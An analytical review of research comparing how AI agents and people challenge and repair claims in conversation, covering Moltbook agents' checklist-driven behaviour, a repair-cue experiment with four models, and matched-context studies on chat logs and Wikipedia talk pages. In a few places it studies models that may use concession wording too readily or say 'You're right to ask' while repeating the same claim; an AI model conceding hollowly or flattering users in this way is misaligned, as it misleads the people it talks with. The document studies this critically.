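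An agent may never see an objection if its checklist has no step for reading replies to old comments. Suppose Ana were an agent and Ben questioned her bus time ten minutes after her session ended. When the scheduler started a new session half an hour later, she might read the newest posts and never open the old thread. Coders would record an unanswered challenge, although she had never seen it. This may be common, since 91.4% of post authors on Moltbook never returned to their own threads. The study cites earlier work in which 30% to 40% of Reddit posters took part in theirs.

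The researchers used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date changes to the instructions, and found six in 40 days. Hard limits, such as caps on posting rate, changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist.

The study traces three large shifts in activity to changes in the instructions. Between 4 and 6 February, comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day. On 11 and 12 February, agents created up to 148,897 posts a day, while daily comments fell below 10,000. Daily posts halved after the checklist was redesigned on 1 March.

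This compares a whole site before and after its agents' instructions changed, with no group of agents that kept the old ones. Press attention and the interest of the agents' owners were also changing during those weeks. The speed of the response is good evidence that the new instructions had an effect, because agents that download them every half hour should change within hours, while fading interest would usually act more slowly. It is also persuasive that the same request had an effect in only one of its two forms, advice or a checklist step.

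The rates in both comparisons with people are averages over agents that followed different instructions. Zhang and colleagues' snapshot includes both February shifts, and Hua and colleagues' includes the redesign as well. Calculating challenge and return rates separately for each version of the file would be more informative. If authors began returning much more often on the day that a step for answering replies appeared, that would suggest the checklist caused their earlier silence.

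Shared instructions also limit what we can learn by sampling more agents. Hua and colleagues had 239 relevant Moltbook replies from 140 accounts. After allowing for accounts that replied more than once, they estimated the gap in challenges per reply at 16.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.4 to 21.6. The interval leaves out coding error and treats different accounts as independent. But most of these accounts probably followed the same checklist, so adding a thousand more would make the estimate for Moltbook more precise without showing how agents behave under a different checklist.

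### An experiment on seeing the challenge

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the setting more directly by giving models a challenge and varying the information they were given with it. The researchers wrote five exchanges of a claim and a challenge, one for each pair of communities. The model had to reply as the person who had made the claim, in one of ten personas that differed in traits such as deference and confidence.

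The researchers varied three things:

- The model either saw the text of the challenge or learned only that a reply existed.
- It either received a message that another user had replied to its post or saw only the state of the thread.
- In half the conditions, an extra sentence indicated that the conversation could go back and forth.

That makes eight conditions. Each model wrote 12,000 replies (8 conditions × 5 exchanges × 10 personas × 10 samples × 3 temperatures), and the four models wrote 48,000 in total. The software searched each reply for the repair cues from the main study. The table averages the results over the three temperatures.

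| Model | Repair cue, challenge visible | Repair cue, challenge hidden | Effect of seeing it | Effect of notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 8% | +33 points | +4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 11% | +38 points | −5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 32% | +35 points | +28 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52% | 42% | +10 points | +17 points |

Showing each model the challenge increased its use of repair cues, and had a larger effect than notification in every model except gpt-oss-20B. The extra sentence about going back and forth changed the rate by at most seven points.

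A visible challenge also gave the model about 500 more characters to read, which could have influenced its reply whatever the text said. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write another 1,800 replies after it read a friendly comment of the same length on the same topic. It used a repair cue in 7.3% of these replies, compared with 40.9% when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it saw no text. The effect therefore came from the content of the challenge rather than its length.

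The main objection is that a model could match the cue list by writing "You're right to ask" and then repeat its claim. The experiment therefore shows that models use more concession-like wording when they see a challenge, but not that they repair more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar rates in Moltbook and the experiment are not independent confirmation, because both use the same cue list.

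The neutral comment contained no disagreement, so comparing it with the challenge does not show whether the model was responding to the particular problem with its claim or only to the language of dispute. A better control would show the model an equally blunt challenge to somebody else's claim. Trained people could also read a few hundred of the 48,000 replies and judge whether each one answered the objection.

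A second limitation is that the model always had to reply. On Moltbook, the process usually fails earlier, because the author does not come back. The repair rate depends on both steps:

repairs per challenge = share of authors who return × share of returning authors who repair

If 1.2% of authors returned and 41% of those used a repair cue, the repair rate would be about 0.5%. Agents that conceded whenever they saw an objection could therefore still produce a rate close to the one observed on Moltbook.

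Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5.4's rate of repair cues fell to between 2.2% and 3.2%, close to Moltbook's zero, when it had no text, no notification and no extra sentence. This resemblance explains little, because GPT-5.4 used repair cues far more often in the condition they consider most realistic for Moltbook, where an agent revisits its thread and sees the challenge without a notification. A low rate among forced replies is also a different failure from a low rate caused by absent authors.

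The same cue list matched about 9% of challenged authors' direct replies on Reddit, less than a quarter of GPT-5.4's rate. This comparison with people is rough, because a third of the detected Reddit challenges were false positives, which left some authors with nothing to repair, and the experimental challenges were probably clearer. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that models that see an objection are less willing than people to use the language of concession. They may even use it too readily, but the study can't show whether they do, because its challenges covered only five exchanges and it did not score whether yielding was justified.

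### Models in human conversations

Another approach is to take a real human conversation, stop it just before one message, and have a model write that message instead. The human's message and the model's then reply to the same text at the same point in the conversation, so age, thread depth and topic are the same for both. This begins to fill the missing cell for agents in a human setting, though only one message at a time.

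Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, used this design with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections and had the model replace the supporter, the teacher or the person asking for a charity donation, depending on the collection. They coded follow-up questions, acknowledgements and clarification requests. Clarification requests are the closest of these to a challenge, though asking what someone means doesn't necessarily dispute anything.

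| Share of messages (human / model) | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

They report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. The nine drops in the table average slightly less, about 73%, and vary widely. In the English lessons, for example, the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

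The coding rules probably created part of the gap in acknowledgements. Each message received only one label, and an acknowledgement counted only if the message did nothing else. A teacher's "I see" qualified, but a model's "I can understand why that would make you feel down", followed by advice, did not. Models tend to write longer messages, so their messages were less likely to meet this definition.

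The model's instructions also affected its behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues used a few sentences in the prompt to tell GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge what people said, but not to overdo it. Follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations then rose from 10.8% of messages, which was below the human rate, to 42.3%, well above it. Matching the conversation had therefore not fully removed the effect of the setting, because the prompt is part of the setting and the people had received different instructions.

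In an experiment with the open model Mistral 7B, the model's agreement with people about when to use these acts declined during preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one dataset used for this training, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A gap between people and one model may therefore reflect that model's training rather than a trait common to language models.

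Two people can also respond differently to the same conversation, so agreement between people is a useful reference point. The researchers asked pairs of mental health professionals to write the next message in 50 of the emotional support conversations. Kappa between the professionals was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgements, compared with 0.12 and 0.03 between GPT-3.5 and the original supporters. The model did worse, but the professionals' agreement was also too low to justify expecting a model to match each human message.

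GPT-4 assigned the codes and averaged an F1 of 0.89 on held-out conversations, but this test included only human messages. Two of the researchers also read 160 cases in which a person had used an act and the model had not, and jointly identified a type of omission in 82.5% of them. This is some evidence that the gap was real, but it does not give the coder's error rate on model text, because the sample excluded cases where the coder had found an act in the model's message.

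### Real conversations with models

The 2025 successor, *Navigating Rifts*, by Shaikh and colleagues, studied real conversations between people and language models from WildChat and Bing Chat. It compared them with MultiWOZ, in which one person plays an automated assistant and another asks for help with tasks such as bookings. Although the conversations and tasks are not matched, this is the only one of these studies that includes people in a role normally given to a machine.

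The study reports that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for or offer clarification, and sixteen times less likely to follow up. The humans in this comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their messages, so the gap in clarification disappears when assistants are compared with assistants. However, the bookings in MultiWOZ may need less clarification than the open-ended requests that people bring to chatbots.

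The assistant role explains only part of the models' behaviour. Users followed up 15.6 times as often as the models, but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

People's behaviour varied with the conversation. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to models in one collection, but in only 3% of their messages to human assistants in the other, so there is no fixed human rate with which to compare agents.

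Models produced more acknowledgements than people, the reverse of the 2023 result. The later codebook also counted repeating part of the request before answering it as an acknowledgement. This broader definition would push the results in this direction, but it may not explain the whole reversal because the models and conversations had also changed.

The researchers checked the coder, GPT-4o-mini, against ten conversations they had labelled from each collection, and its average F1 was 0.75. Such a small sample would contain few clarifications by models, so it gives little idea of whether the coder missed more clarifications in models' messages than in people's.

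### Persona agents on Wikipedia

The most recent of these studies, *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026), uses a setting closer to a forum. It put agents into discussions from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about what an article should contain. Four current models, which the paper does not name, each wrote the next comment in place of a real editor. The test covered almost 33,000 comments in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. In some conditions the model received a profile of the editor or a description of how that editor behaved, and in another it received 5 to 20 of the editor's earlier comments.

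The researchers coded ten acts. Three are close to the acts in this field: criticism of the article, a negative attitude towards another editor or rejection of what they said, and partial acceptance. They compared each act's share of all acts in human comments with its share in agent comments.

Agents criticised the article about as much as people did. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, averaged over the models in English with no information about the editor. But agents were less negative towards other editors, by 2 to 10 points depending on the model and condition. They also made more requests and promised more changes, while people more often reported changes they had already made.

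A study with a single code for challenge could miss this pattern. Agents and people would look alike if the code covered only objections to content, but agents would look much more agreeable than people if it covered only rejection of other editors. Both results would be correct for these discussions, but their average would not accurately describe either kind of challenge.

The denominator also matters, because people and models with equal shares of criticism may still make different numbers of criticisms per comment. The researchers used shares because agents' comments, though longer, were less dense in acts. When given no information about the editor, the models averaged 99 to 238 words per comment, compared with 63 for people.

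Showing the model an editor's earlier comments brought its mix of acts closest to the human one, while describing the editor's background made little difference. Even with the earlier comments, agents remained less negative than people. This gap is better evidence of a tendency in the speaker than a comparison between two sites would be, because it persisted in the same threads, with four models and several sets of instructions.

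The main weakness is the coder, which Fucci and colleagues checked only on English talk pages written by people, not on agents' comments or in the other four languages. Its F1 was 0.76 overall, about 0.65 for negative attitudes and no higher than 0.42 for partial acceptance, which is too low to support a conclusion about concession. If agents reject suggestions more politely than people do, the coder may miss those rejections and create some of the gap.

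### What one matched message leaves out

Even in the same thread, the editor and the agent are in different positions. The editor may have just changed the article and can report it, while the agent has changed nothing and can only promise a change. This may explain much of the difference in reports and promises between them.

The editor also chose to write, while the agent had to comment every time. People who read a discussion and had no objection often said nothing, so they do not appear in the data. This selection could make people look more critical than agents even if both would object to the same proportion of what they read. A fairer test would let the agent stay silent, and would also include points where an editor read the thread and did not reply, though talk pages do not record who was reading.

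A single message also can't show how a dispute develops. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found that a message had a 12% chance of dealing with a misunderstanding overall, and a 30% chance if a previous message had done so. A matched-context design returns to the human conversation after every message, so an agent never has to face the consequences of its own poor reply or decide whether to come back.

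Zhang and colleagues suggest running the same models on a platform with threads like Reddit's, which would show how agents behave in a setting like the one people use. To test people under the agents' routine, researchers would have to ask them to visit a forum every half hour, follow a checklist and leave without a record of where they had commented, as Moltbook's agents do. If people also stopped answering challenges, much of the gap between agents and people would be due to the routine.
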